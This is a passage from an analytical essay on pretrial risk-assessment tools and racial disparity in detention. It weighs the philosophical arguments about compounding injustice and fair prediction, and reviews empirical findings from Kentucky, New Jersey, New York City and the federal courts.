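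Detention affects measured risk more directly through convictions. Suppose two men face the same charge, one in jail and the other at home. The jailed man pleads guilty to go home, while prosecutors drop the other man's case. If both are arrested again, the PSA gives the man who pleaded guilty an extra point for his prior conviction on each of its scales, although the two may have behaved identically.

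### Missed court dates

Missed court dates need separate treatment because people miss court for different reasons than they commit crimes. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme reduced the total hours arrestees spent in jail by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while new arrests rose by only 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. When a tool or study combines the two outcomes, as Arnold and colleagues did, the total does not show which one release increases.

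Measurement bias is less of a concern for missed court dates than for arrests, because courts observe absences directly. But judges may excuse one absence and issue a warrant for another, and policing affects how many hearings a person has. If a defendant has a 10% chance of missing each hearing, the chance of missing at least one is 19% over two hearings and 47% over six. People who are arrested often therefore tend to accumulate more missed court dates, even if they are as reliable as anyone else. This could explain part of the racial difference in Virginia, where Black defendants had more than twice as many missed court dates on average.

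The rest may come from forgetting, which court reminders can partly prevent, or from unequal conditions, such as whether a defendant has a car or can take a morning off work, though none of these studies measures them.

### What a perfect tool would find

Green's perfect tool predicts offending rather than arrests, so its labels depend on how much of the recorded gap between Black and white defendants reflects a real difference in offending. Suppose 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants have a recorded new offence, and assume for simplicity that the white figure is correct.

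| Why the recorded rates differ | Black defendants who would offend | White defendants who would offend | Ratio under a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing only | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Half policing, half a real difference | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| A real difference only | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| A real difference, with police missing more Black offenders | 35% | 20% | 1.75 |

In the first row, accurate assessment removes the disparity and Green's argument does not apply, though developers would still have to find better data, which may be impossible. In the other rows, a disparity remains, and its size varies widely. The evidence suggests that drug offences fit the first row and serious violence fits the third or fourth.

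The effects of jail count as a real difference in this table if they change what people do. A perfect tool would give a high-risk label to a man who offends because detention made him lose his job, and Green could object that the state created the risk it now cites against the man. But a perfect tool would give no weight to a conviction that lengthened a man's record without changing his behaviour, so the disparity from such convictions comes from the imperfect tools that courts use.

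Racial differences in measured risk also depend on which offences a tool predicts. Mayson notes that white men commit most mass shootings and a disproportionate share of high-stakes financial crime, so a perfect tool for predicting those crimes would probably rank white defendants higher. A tool that predicted every offence, including drug use, might find almost no racial difference. If 40% of each group would use illegal drugs, and another 10% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants would commit violence, that tool would label 50% of Black defendants and 45% of white defendants high risk, a ratio of 1.1. A tool that predicted only violence would label 10% and 5% high risk, a ratio of 2, but far fewer people of either race would be jailed.

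## Whether it is wrong to detain people for accurately predicted risk

Suppose a court knows that a defendant will commit a burglary if it releases him, and that he would not have turned to burglary without the segregation and bad schools he grew up with. Green holds that jailing him would be unjust. Many people who accept Green's facts would answer that a judge who knows a burglary is coming has good reason to stop it, whatever its causes. Green also writes mainly about communities, while a judge needs to know whether she would be wronging this defendant. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains how jailing him might wrong him.

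### Compounding injustice

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that anyone who deals with a victim of injustice has a moral reason not to compound that injustice, separate from any duty to compensate the victim or reform society. In her sense, people compound an injustice when they take it or its immediate effects as their reason for acting, and their action adds to the harm or prolongs it.

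Her clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, and the risk is especially high for those who leave their abusers, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge Amy more. The insurer did not abuse Amy, but it charges her more because of the abuse, so the abuse also costs her money.

In another example, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills, and she lacks them because the government underfunded her school. The employer rejects her for her lack of skills, not for the injustice itself, but Hellman thinks that acting on an immediate effect of an injustice is close enough to compound it. Darnell earns less than he should because employers discriminated against him. His lender stops relying on salary and uses machine learning to find other predictors of repayment, such as credit history, health and marital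 status. Discrimination may have made him worse off in all three respects, so the lender may still compound the same injustice.

People detained for accurately predicted risk cannot complain of a mistake. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate from injustice that produces the facts recorded in accurate data, much as Green distinguishes Human Bias from Population Inequity. Better data can correct the inaccuracies, but it cannot undo the injustice behind accurately recorded facts.

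Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, takes this idea from a 1969 case, *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States*, about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The court held that an employer who necessarily carries past discrimination into the present is still discriminating, except to the extent that safety and efficiency require it. Defenders of pretrial detention would respond that their case also rests on safety.

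### How much the reason weighs

In the invented court, about 100 of the 300 high-risk Black defendants were high-risk because of oppression, but nobody could tell which ones. This is a difficulty for Green's argument, and Hellman's principle helps because it applies even when a judge does not know. A judge acting on the best evidence has a reason not to jail someone if jail would probably or even possibly compound an injustice, and the reason is stronger the more likely that is. On those figures, this reason would apply to each of the 300 at perhaps a third of its full strength.

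The principle fits some defendants better than others. Many steps lie between a segregated neighbourhood and a burglary, including the burglar's own decisions, so the burglary is a much less immediate effect of injustice than Aliyah's poor skills. The principle better fits the man who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, because a court that counts his conviction uses the immediate effect of an earlier detention against him. But a perfect tool would ignore a conviction that had not changed his behaviour, and so would remove some of the clearest cases of compounding.

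Hellman also says that other reasons can outweigh hers. Suppose someone's partner is abusive because he was himself a victim of abuse. Leaving him would add to the harm he has already suffered. Hellman counts this as a reason to give him time to seek help, but not one strong enough to require anyone to stay. She accepts that in hiring and lending the principle may change the result only for candidates who fall slightly short.

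The same may be true of detention. Suppose a court could measure harms on one scale, where a month in jail counts as 10 and compounding an injustice adds 2. A perfect tool predicts what each defendant would do that month if released.

| What he would do if released | Harm to the victim | Jail him if only the two harms count? | Jail him if compounding also counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplift | 1 | No | No |
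| Burgle a house | 11 | Yes | No |
| Seriously injure someone | 50 | Yes | Yes |

The concern about compounding injustice changes the decision only for the burglar. Hellman does not say how much weight a judge should give it, and a judge who gave it more would release more people. But no plausible weight would lead a judge to release someone she knew was about to kill. Hellman's principle therefore supports a higher threshold for detention, and a complete ban would need another argument.

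### Whether the cause of a disadvantage matters

Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, agrees with Hellman that decisions based on accurate predictions can be wrong. But in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he denies that the history behind a person's disadvantage is what makes such decisions wrong.

Eidelson tries to explain Hellman's examples in other ways. Amy is already badly off through no fault of her own, and many people think we should avoid adding burdens to such people, whether they suffered a wrong or an accident. The insurer may also seem to accept domestic abuse as an ordinary fact of business. Eidelson thinks these two concerns leave nothing for a separate wrong of compounding injustice to explain.

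Eidelson adapts a case of Hellman's in which a state refuses early release to prisoners who suffered child abuse, because abuse predicts reoffending. This makes most people uneasy. Eidelson then imagines that the state uses a personality test for violent tendencies, and that one prisoner fails it because he was abused as a child. The state would give the same test in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man the same as anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

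Pretrial tools are more like the personality test. The PSA, for example, counts convictions and missed hearings, and Eidelson thinks criminal history would predict reoffending even in a just society. Hellman would reply that a court still uses the effects of injustice against the defendant. In her answer to Eidelson, she kept her view and suggested that their intuitions may differ.

Eidelson's case is persuasive, but it leaves out who committed the earlier wrong. Suppose the prisoner was abused in a state-run children's home. The test is just as neutral, but the state now seems to have a special reason to hesitate before keeping him locked up. This matters for bail because governments drew the lending maps and ran the schools.

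The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also doubts the principle. According to Aarhus University's *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he thinks a duty not to harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the examples better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. The university's *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* reports his argument that decisions based on tools such as COMPAS rarely violate some versions of Hellman's duty.

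Eidelson would replace Hellman's principle with a concern about the future. He argues that a society suffers special harm when disadvantage follows race. Employers and others use race as a shortcut for qualities they cannot see, and people who expect this have less reason to develop those qualities. Segregation concentrates the damage, and stigma reduces public sympathy, as he thinks happened with crack in Black communities but not with opioids in white ones. He concludes that decisions that add to the pattern are objectionable even if they judge everyone accurately, and would be just as objectionable if the pattern had arisen innocently.

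This view is closer to Green's concern with communities than Hellman's is, and it does not require tracing a defendant's risk to a past wrong. But it depends on how detention affects the pattern. Eidelson gives the example of a bank that relaxes its lending rules so that more Black applicants get mortgages. If many of them then lose their homes, the change may make the pattern worse. Similarly, releasing more Black defendants would weaken the pattern if they kept their jobs, but could strengthen it if they hurt their neighbours.

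### Fair predictions with unfair causes

Some philosophers reply that an accurate prediction treats a person fairly regardless of what caused the predicted risk. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden describes people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reports the number on each coin. Hedden argues that this predictor is perfectly fair because it uses only the relevant fact about each person and ignores which room they are in.

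Now suppose the predictor must say "heads" or "tails", and says "heads" for every coin with a chance of heads above one half. Room A has 30 people with 80% coins and 10 with 20% coins, and Room B has 10 with 80% coins and 30 with 20% coins. On average, 14 people in Room A get tails, and the predictor wrongly said "heads" for 6 of them, or 43%. In Room B, 26 people get tails, and the predictor was wrong about 2 of them, or 8%. These false positive rates are very unequal even though the procedure is fair.

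Hedden concludes that fairness does not require equal false positive rates or most other statistical criteria, with calibration as a possible exception. The philosopher Robert Long similarly argues that whether false positive rates are equal is morally irrelevant. Philosophers disagree about calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects it as a requirement because people do not usually think an employer is unfairly biased when its hiring lacks calibration. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, treats equal predictive values as the only test of whether a procedure is non-discriminatory, and distributive justice as a separate question.

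These arguments are strong objections to ProPublica's charge that unequal error rates alone made COMPAS biased, but much weaker ones to Green, whose example is a tool that makes no errors and passes both sides' tests. Suppose someone sneaked into Room A the night before and swapped half the coins for worse ones, and the house locks up everyone whose coin will land heads. The predictor is as fair as before, but the people with swapped coins could reasonably ask why they should bear the whole burden of what someone else did to them. Hinsch's distinction lets us ask separately whether a prediction is fair and whether it is fair to act on it in a particular way.

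### The victims' claims

Pretrial decisions can harm potential victims as well as high-risk defendants. If a court releases a Black defendant who will seriously injure someone, his victim may well have grown up on the same street and suffered the same injustices.

This is a serious difficulty for any argument that starts from oppression. Releasing the defendant because of what society did to him may shift the harm to someone society treated just as badly. Hellman's principle does not apply to the victim in the same way, because a judge who releases the defendant is not acting on the victim's disadvantage. But the victim has a more basic claim to the state's protection.

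Potential victims have a powerful claim that the invented court should stop the 40 Black defendants who would commit serious violence. They have a much weaker claim that it should jail the other 260 who would be arrested again, some of whom would only be caught with drugs. Jail also may not protect them for long, because Dobbie and colleagues' results suggest that later offending may offset the crime that detention prevents. The defendant's own family lives in the same neighbourhood as the potential victims.

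Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, would weigh these effects together by judging a criminal justice tool on the net burden it places on a racial minority, including its long-term effect on racial stratification. He stresses harms to people whom the police never arrest, such as prisoners' children. A tool that jailed more Black defendants could still pass this test if it protected Black residents enough, and perfect calibration would not guarantee a pass.

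However, a net burden adds together gains and losses that fall on different people. If detaining ten men saves their neighbourhood more suffering than it causes, the neighbourhood is better off, but any of the ten could still say that he has lost his job for other people's benefit. Counting the community's interests therefore answers Green's complaint about communities better than it answers a complaint from one detainee.

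### What an unjust state may still do

Hellman thinks an insurer should hesitate to charge Amy more for having been abused, even though it did not abuse her, because it decides whether to make the harm worse. The same reasoning applies to a judge who did not segregate the city. Hellman recognises that an insurer that alone charged abused women the ordinary price might lose business to its competitors, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary. Similarly, a judge who releases more people than her colleagues will take the blame for any crime those people commit, while a legislature can raise the detention threshold for every judge at once.

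The objection is weaker when the state makes it, since the state may share responsibility for the conditions that led to the crime. Ariturk (2019), in *A Dilemma for Criminal Justice Under Social Injustice*, quotes the philosopher Victor Tadros, who says that a state in this position acts "as a judge when it ought to be a co-defendant". Ariturk describes a dilemma in which the state does people a further injustice if it punishes them for crimes connected to conditions it failed to fix, but fails their victims if it does not. Tadros and the philosopher Antony Duff accept that the state may sometimes punish violent crime as the lesser of two evils.

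According to Ariturk, the Harvard philosopher Tommie Shelby bases his argument in *Dark Ghettos* (2016) on reciprocity, the idea that citizens owe obedience to the law in return for basic rights and a decent minimum standard of living. Shelby thinks the United States has broken this bargain with the residents of its poorest Black neighbourhoods. He concludes that the state has lost its authority to create new duties for them, and that it cannot condemn them for breaking laws that are binding only because the state enacted them. His examples of such offences include drug possession and shoplifting.

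Murder and rape are different because they are serious wrongs whatever the law says. Shelby thinks even an unjust state may penalise them if its courts are fair enough, because anyone may protect vulnerable people and the penalties need not express moral condemnation. Duus-Otterström and Kelly (2019), in *Injustice and the right to punish*, similarly conclude that a state that has lost the standing to blame offenders through its own injustice needs some other basis for punishing them.

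Shelby writes about punishment, but his view also bears on detention. Courts say that preventive detention is regulation and expresses no blame, so it seems to fit his theory better than an ordinary prison sentence. But the theory would sharply limit which predictions could justify detention. The PSA's new-arrest score covers arrests for any offence, including drug possession. If the state cannot demand that an oppressed man obey the law against drug possession, it can hardly jail him because he will probably break it. The theory also makes it doubtful that he has a duty to attend a hearing on such a charge, although he could still expect consequences for missing it.

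Ariturk thinks Shelby's answer fails because preventing harm by punishing people neglects the harm to those punished, and because even accurate predictions perpetuate injustice. She concludes that punishment can be just only if society is. If she is right, a state that detains an oppressed defendant to stop a murder is justified but still wrongs him. It would then owe him something in return, such as decent conditions, an early trial and compensation for lost wages. American courts generally give released defendants nothing in return for their detention.

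Shelby's theory also leaves a gap unrelated to oppression. People may use force to stop an attack that is happening or about to happen, but a tool predicts what someone might do over months, perhaps before he has thought of doing it.

### The defendant and his brother

Suppose two brothers each have a 30% chance of committing a robbery in the next three months, and police charge one of them with shoplifting. In many places a judge could now detain him as dangerous or restrict him until his trial, while his brother would face no restrictions. In *Dangerous Defendants*, Mayson finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical distinction between a defendant and an equally dangerous person who has not been charged, and so no reason to apply a different risk standard to defendants.

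No court has convicted the accused brother, so the charge does not establish that he has done wrong and lost some of his protection against detention. If he did steal, the proper response is a sentence for theft. Both brothers are responsible for the danger they pose, so that responsibility cannot justify detaining only one of them. The charge may be evidence that the accused brother is more dangerous, but the 30% estimate already takes it into account.

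Practical differences do not help much either. Pretrial detention ends with the case, and a defendant gets notice and a hearing. But a legislature could also give the uncharged brother a hearing and limit how long he is held. Most people would still be appalled to see him in jail, which suggests that procedure is not what they care about most.

Mayson argues that to detain a defendant as dangerous, the state should have to show that it would be justified in detaining anyone who posed the same danger. The state could meet this requirement by detaining more people without charge. If that seems intolerable, it should raise the standard for detaining defendants. The argument does not apply to flight risk, the older reason for detention, because only a defendant has a trial to miss.

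In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Mayson and Megan Stevenson later tried to determine how dangerous a person must be to justify detention. They read *Salerno* as leaving that question open while appearing to permit detention whenever its benefits outweigh its harms. To compare the harms of crime and detention, they asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a certain time in jail. The answers implied that even short stays in jail do grave harm, so only a very high risk of serious crime could justify one. They concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed that much risk.

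If people think a month in jail is as bad as being robbed, then jailing a man for a month because he has a 25% chance of committing a robbery in that time does four times as much harm as it prevents. The calculation is the same for a rich white defendant and a poor Black one, and by this standard much of current pretrial detention would be wrong regardless of race.

### Whether certainty changes the answer

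A perfect tool would remove one objection to preventive detention, because nobody would go to jail for a crime he would not have committed. In the last example, the court would jail one man instead of four to prevent one robbery, and would cause about as much harm as it prevented. If the crime were a murder, jailing him would prevent far more harm than it caused.

Even certainty that someone will commit a minor crime does little to justify detaining them. A month in jail harms a shoplifter much more than losing a few goods harms a shop. Courts would also still have to ask whether a milder measure would prevent the crime.

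Real tools work from criminal records, so someone defending pretrial detention can say that courts know more about people who have been through the system. With a perfect tool, they would no longer have that argument, because the tool would work equally well on anyone. If it predicted with certainty that the uncharged brother would commit a robbery, the court would have the same reason to jail him as to jail the defendant. Someone who would jail only the defendant must believe that the charge matters for some reason other than prediction, and Mayson argues that no such reason is clear.

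People who would leave both brothers free may think that the state should let a person decide for himself not to commit a crime. A state may quarantine a healthy-looking carrier who has done nothing wrong, but he can infect others without choosing to, whereas a robbery happens only if someone chooses to commit it. Jailing a man for a robbery he has not planned treats his future choices as a fact about him, like a virus, and denies him the chance to prove the prediction wrong.

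By assumption, the defendant would do what was predicted. His victim might reasonably ask why she should suffer a broken jaw to preserve his chance to choose well when everyone knew how he would choose. For murder or a serious assault, this reply seems strong enough to justify detention if nothing less would work. It is weaker for smaller harms, and it does not apply at all to a prediction that police will arrest someone, which may come true because of what the police do. A real court also could not show a detainee that its forecast was right, because jail prevents the event that would have proved it.

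### Which objections depend on race

Suppose three defendants are equally certain to commit the same kind of burglary. One is a Black man whose risk comes from discrimination and a segregated neighbourhood. Another is a white man who turned to theft after an accident left him poor. The third is a white man from a comfortable family who steals for excitement. The table shows which of them each objection to detention protects.

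| Reason against detaining him | Black man harmed by discrimination | White man harmed by an accident | White man from a comfortable family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention would compound an injustice | Yes | No | No |
| It would burden someone who is already badly off | Yes | Yes | No |
| It would add to a racial pattern of disadvantage | Yes | No | No |
| He has not committed the burglary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

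Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. If they should, her reason would extend to the man who had the accident. Her example is Brett, whose father and brother are in prison. A parole board that counted his family against him would seem to treat him badly even if nobody had wronged him.

An objection based on the pattern of disadvantage could also protect a Black man whose family is wealthy. His risk would owe nothing to poverty, but detaining him would still add to the number of Black people in jail. Hellman's principle might not protect him, so a court that applied both the objection and the principle would have to treat Black defendants with different histories differently. American law would probably not allow the court to consider race at all.

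A general limit on detention avoids that problem, and all four reasons support one. But two of them, the arguments about compounding injustice and racial patterns, would not apply if the three men came from a society with no racial difference in risk and no history of discrimination. Even then, the man who had the accident could ask the court not to add to his troubles, and each of the three could say that he had not committed a burglary.

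## What happened to racial disparities where courts used the tools

Courts use imperfect tools and leave the decision to a judge. Officials choose what advice to attach to each score, and judges choose whether to follow it, so a racial gap can grow or shrink at either step. Researchers have measured what happened in Kentucky, New Jersey, New York City and the federal courts.

### Kentucky: new advice, same scores

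Kentucky judges usually decide bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a pretrial officer calls a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decides in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. From March 2011 to June 2013, officers scored defendants with the same checklist, which covered items such as missed court dates, pending cases and whether the defendant had a verified local address. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the score.

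From 8 June 2011, a new state law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges require no money from anyone labeled low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed could give the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". About 90% of cases fell into these two categories, but judges had been releasing people without a money condition in only 32% of cases, so the legislature was asking for a very large change.

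According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed the recommendation every time, but it rose by only 4 points.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the law to separate the effect of advice from the effect of a score. In June 2011, Kentucky's courts introduced advice for low- and moderate-risk defendants only, while the scoring method stayed the same. High-risk defendants could serve as a comparison group because anything else that changed in the courts that summer should have affected them too. In about 131,000 bail decisions, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without a money condition rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a starting rate of 31%.

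That is a large effect for advice that gave most judges no new information. Albright attributes it to a change in who takes the blame. If a judge asks for no money and the defendant is later arrested for a violent crime, the judge can say that the legislature recommended bail without money. Results for defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors support this explanation. Judges could see those facts without the label, but bail without money still became 14 to 15 percentage points more common for this group, up from 66%.

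Some judges may have ignored the labels until the law required judges to consider them, so part of the effect may have come from the scores. Albright (2025), a revision of the same paper, estimated that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other cases, it found that the advice alone made bail without money 30% to 40% more common for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

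Esthappan's interviews suggested that judges use scores to shield themselves from blame, mostly when they detain people. In Kentucky, the scores instead shielded judges who released people, because the legislature had written the recommendations to favour release. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed release recommendations from its tool, and its release rate then fell by half, according to research by Hausman that Albright cites. The agency changed its scores at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

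### Why white defendants gained more in Kentucky

Before the law, Kentucky's judges granted bail without money to about 30% of Black defendants and 31% of white defendants. The advice raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, and the increase was also larger for white defendants than for Black defendants with identical scores.

The scores account for only part of the gap that opened. Black defendants scored higher on average, 6.4 points against 5.3, largely because of missed court dates and past convictions. If judges had followed the advice in every case, Black defendants would have received bail without money 3.3 percentage points less often than white defendants. The actual difference was 9.3 percentage points, and the other 6 came from judges departing from the advice.

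Few of these departures seem to come from judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. When Albright compared defendants before the same judge, the racial difference in the effect shrank by three-quarters, and what remained was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference arose mainly because judges with many Black defendants responded less to the advice. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the advice.

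An invented example shows how this produces a gap. A state has one rural judge and one urban judge, and all their defendants are at low or moderate risk.

| | Rural judge | City judge | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 950 | 600 | 1,550 |
| Black defendants | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Bail without money, before the advice | 30% | 30% | 30% of each group |
| Bail without money, after the advice | 50% | 35% | 44% of white, 37% of Black |

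Each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, but a 7-point gap opens because most Black defendants come before the judge who changed less. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same law (2018) found the same pattern in release rates. When she compared defendants within the same courts, she found that the law had not changed racial disparity.

Albright suggests that judges with more Black defendants might have responded less because they had more experience, faced harder elections, or had seen more of the people they released miss court or get arrested again. Judges in Kentucky are elected, and a recommendation from the state legislature may protect them less in some counties than in others.

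After the law, Black defendants received bail without money more often than before, but they fell behind white defendants, who had previously received it at the same rate. The gap also arose because judges followed the tool's advice unevenly, so a more accurate tool would not have closed it unless it also made the city judges more willing to take that advice.

### New Jersey: a smaller jail population with the same make-up

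New Jersey changed much more at once. From the start of 2017, its courts largely stopped using money bail, scored defendants with the PSA and held hearings to decide whom to detain. The New Jersey Judiciary compared cases from 2017 with cases from 2014, under the old system. It also compared everyone in the state's jails on 3 October 2012 with everyone there on 3 October 2018.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that defendants' average time in jail before trial fell from about 62 days to 37. About 14% of defendants were charged with a new offense while on release, compared with 13% under money bail. High-risk defendants made up 47% of the people in jail in 2018, up from 35% in 2012, so the new system sorted people more closely by risk score.

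New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by 43.9% from the end of 2015, according to Filter's *Working as Intended*, which drew on the New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature*. That count starts a year before the courts began using the PSA, so it includes some decline that the new system cannot have caused directly. Police had also begun to issue more summonses instead of making arrests, so some people never reached a bail hearing. A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the decline came from the summonses, the end of money bail or the tool.

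The racial make-up of the jails barely changed. Law360 reported that Black people were 54% of those in jail in both 2012 and 2018, while white people went from 28% to 30%. The jails held about 3,000 fewer Black people, 1,300 fewer Hispanic people and 1,500 fewer white people in 2018 than in 2012.

Whether those figures look like success depends on whether one uses the ratio or the gap. If a hypothetical jail system shrank from 10,000 people to 6,000 while its racial shares changed as New Jersey's did, the number of Black inmates would fall from 5,400 to 3,240 and the number of white inmates from 2,800 to 1,800. The ratio of Black to white inmates would barely change, from 1.9 to 1.8, but the gap would shrink by 45 percent, from 2,600 to 1,440. Reformers can't assume that a decline will be shared in proportion, because nearly all the benefit of Massachusetts's reform went to white defendants.

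Green's account fits New Jersey quite well. The courts came to hold a group of people with higher risk scores, but that group was as disproportionately Black as the one before it. In its report for 2020, the New Jersey Judiciary acknowledged that the jails still held a disproportionate percentage of Black men and women. The state's experience also shows that detention can fall sharply, even if the disparity remains, when the law changes what happens to low-risk people.

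Green notes that New Jersey officials later made the recommendations attached to the scores stricter, so judges who followed them would detain more people even if the defendants were no different. The share of inmates facing serious charges rose from 74.9% in 2018 to 79.7% in 2020, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Judiciary Releases 2020 Annual Criminal Justice Reform Report* (2021). Harsher treatment of serious charges could explain the rise, but it would also happen if courts kept releasing more people with minor charges, and the pandemic disrupted 2020.

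### New York City: equal advice, unequal decisions

New York City's tool comes closer than most to giving the same advice for every racial group. It predicts only whether a defendant will come to court, the one risk that New York judges may consider. Staff interview people in the holding cells, check their records and score them on seven items. The total runs from 0 to 25, and a higher score means a person is more likely to come to court. Of the people released, 96% of those who scored 25 came to every court date, compared with under half of those who scored 11 or less. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all receive the result before the hearing, with advice to release the person on recognizance, to consider all options, or not to release on recognizance.

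*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 87% of Black defendants, 88% of Hispanic defendants and 85% of white defendants. Judges followed the recommendation in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. The violent felony cases matter most because New York's bail reform left almost all of them eligible for bail.

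| Violent felony cases, 2021–2023 | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release on recognizance | 78% | 78% | 77% |
| Of these, judge granted it | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Of these, judge set bail or ordered detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |

For every 1,000 Black defendants charged with a violent felony, the tool recommended release on recognizance for about 780, and judges granted it to about 200 of them. For every 1,000 white defendants, the tool recommended it for about 770, and judges granted it to about 330 of them. Most of the others in each group got supervised release. The disparity in these cases arose almost entirely after the tool made its recommendations.

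Goh and colleagues think that judges counted some facts twice. A defendant with an old warrant for a missed court date loses points for it. If his score is still high enough, the tool recommends release, because people with records like his nearly always return to court. A judge who notices the warrant and sets bail because of it counts it a second time. Judges were less likely to follow a recommendation to release someone with recent warrants or convictions, a pending case or no current address, although the score already accounted for such facts.

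When the researchers compared defendants with similar records, charges and housing, the difference between Black and white defendants fell from 17 points to 9 for release on recognizance, and from 15 points to 6 for bail or detention. Double counting may explain about half of the disparity. The cause of the rest is unclear because the data did not include the exact charge, and one category combined robbery with homicide and kidnapping, so judges may have seen differences between cases that the researchers could not. The study also does not show whether a judge considered the advice and rejected it or never looked at it.

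Judges probably considered danger, even though the law requires them to consider court attendance. Among people the tool recommended for release on recognizance, judges granted it to 48% of those charged with violent felony assault but only 11% of those charged with violent firearm offences. Related research from the same centre found that felony weapons charges are associated with better court attendance. In violent felony cases where the tool advised against release on recognizance, judges agreed 96% of the time. This is consistent with Esthappan's interviews.

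Compliance also varied by borough. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed a recommendation to release in 72% of cases, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Most people in the Bronx are Black or Hispanic, so this pattern is the opposite of Kentucky's. It is therefore unlikely that judges with many Black defendants resist lenient advice everywhere.

New York's scores also give reason to doubt that accurate prediction must produce a racial disparity. Arnold and colleagues' earlier estimate of a 9-point racial difference in the city's base rates combined missed court dates with new arrests. If Black and white defendants come to court at nearly the same rate, a court relying on a perfect tool that predicted only attendance would detain nearly equal shares of each group. Goh and colleagues cite research that found no statistical link between race and court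 attendance in the city, and they suggest that the tools that have classed Black and Hispanic people as higher risk are those designed to predict arrest.

### The federal courts: a falling ratio

The federal system has used one tool nationwide for more than a decade. Lowenkamp and colleagues examined 653,643 cases involving non-Hispanic Black and white defendants from October 2004 to March 2024. They looked at whether the pretrial officer recommended detention, which judges agree with about 87% of the time. For each month, they divided the share of Black defendants whom officers recommended detaining by the same share for white defendants.

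A straight line fitted to the monthly ratios falls from 1.68 in 2004 to 1.17 in 2024. This means officers recommended detention 68% more often for Black defendants at the start and 17% more often at the end. The starting figure depends on using a straight line. A trend that is allowed to bend falls from 1.56 to about 1.18, which is still a large drop.

The timing of the change in trend is the best evidence that the tool, the PTRA, contributed to the decline. The ratio was rising slightly until October 2011, when officers first completed the PTRA before the hearing for more than half of defendants. It dropped immediately by about 0.08 and then began to fall steadily. The researchers detected no further effect from a July 2014 change that gave officers workload credit for completing the tool. The results held when they adjusted for changes in the detention rate and in the share of violent,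 firearms and certain other charges.

The researchers decline to say that the PTRA caused the fall. Every district adopted it, so there was no comparison group of similar courts without it. Racial disparity was also shrinking elsewhere in the justice system. Lowenkamp and colleagues cite a Council on Criminal Justice analysis in which the ratio of Black to white imprisonment rates in state prisons fell from 8.2 in 2000 to 4.9 in 2020. Federal pretrial officers do not decide who goes to state prison, so something else must have produced most of that decline.

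### Did the ratio fall because courts detained more white defendants?

Federal detention rose over the same two decades. The ratio of Black to white detention rates can fall because fewer Black defendants are detained or because more white defendants are. The study does not report detention rates by race, so the rates in this table are invented to match its ratios.

| Share whom officers recommend detaining | White | Black | Ratio | Gap |
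|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 41% | 69% | 1.68 | 28 points |
| 2024, if officers became stricter with white defendants | 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 10 points |
| 2024, if officers became more lenient with Black defendants | 41% | 48% | 1.17 | 7 points |

In the middle row, no group of defendants is better off than before. Officers recommend detention for slightly more Black defendants and far more white ones, and the Black-to-white ratio falls as much as it does in the bottom row, where 21 of every 100 Black defendants avoid a detention recommendation. Part of the fall comes from the arithmetic limit described earlier, because a ratio of 1.68 is impossible once officers recommend detaining 60% of white defendants.

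The ratio could therefore have fallen largely because more white defendants were facing detention. The overall detention rate rose, and the ratio tends to be lower when that rate is higher. But the overall rate covers all federal defendants, and much of its rise may come from Hispanic defendants, whom the study leaves out, and from undocumented immigrants, whom officers recommend detaining almost automatically. Adjusting for the overall detention rate also hardly changed the break in 2011.

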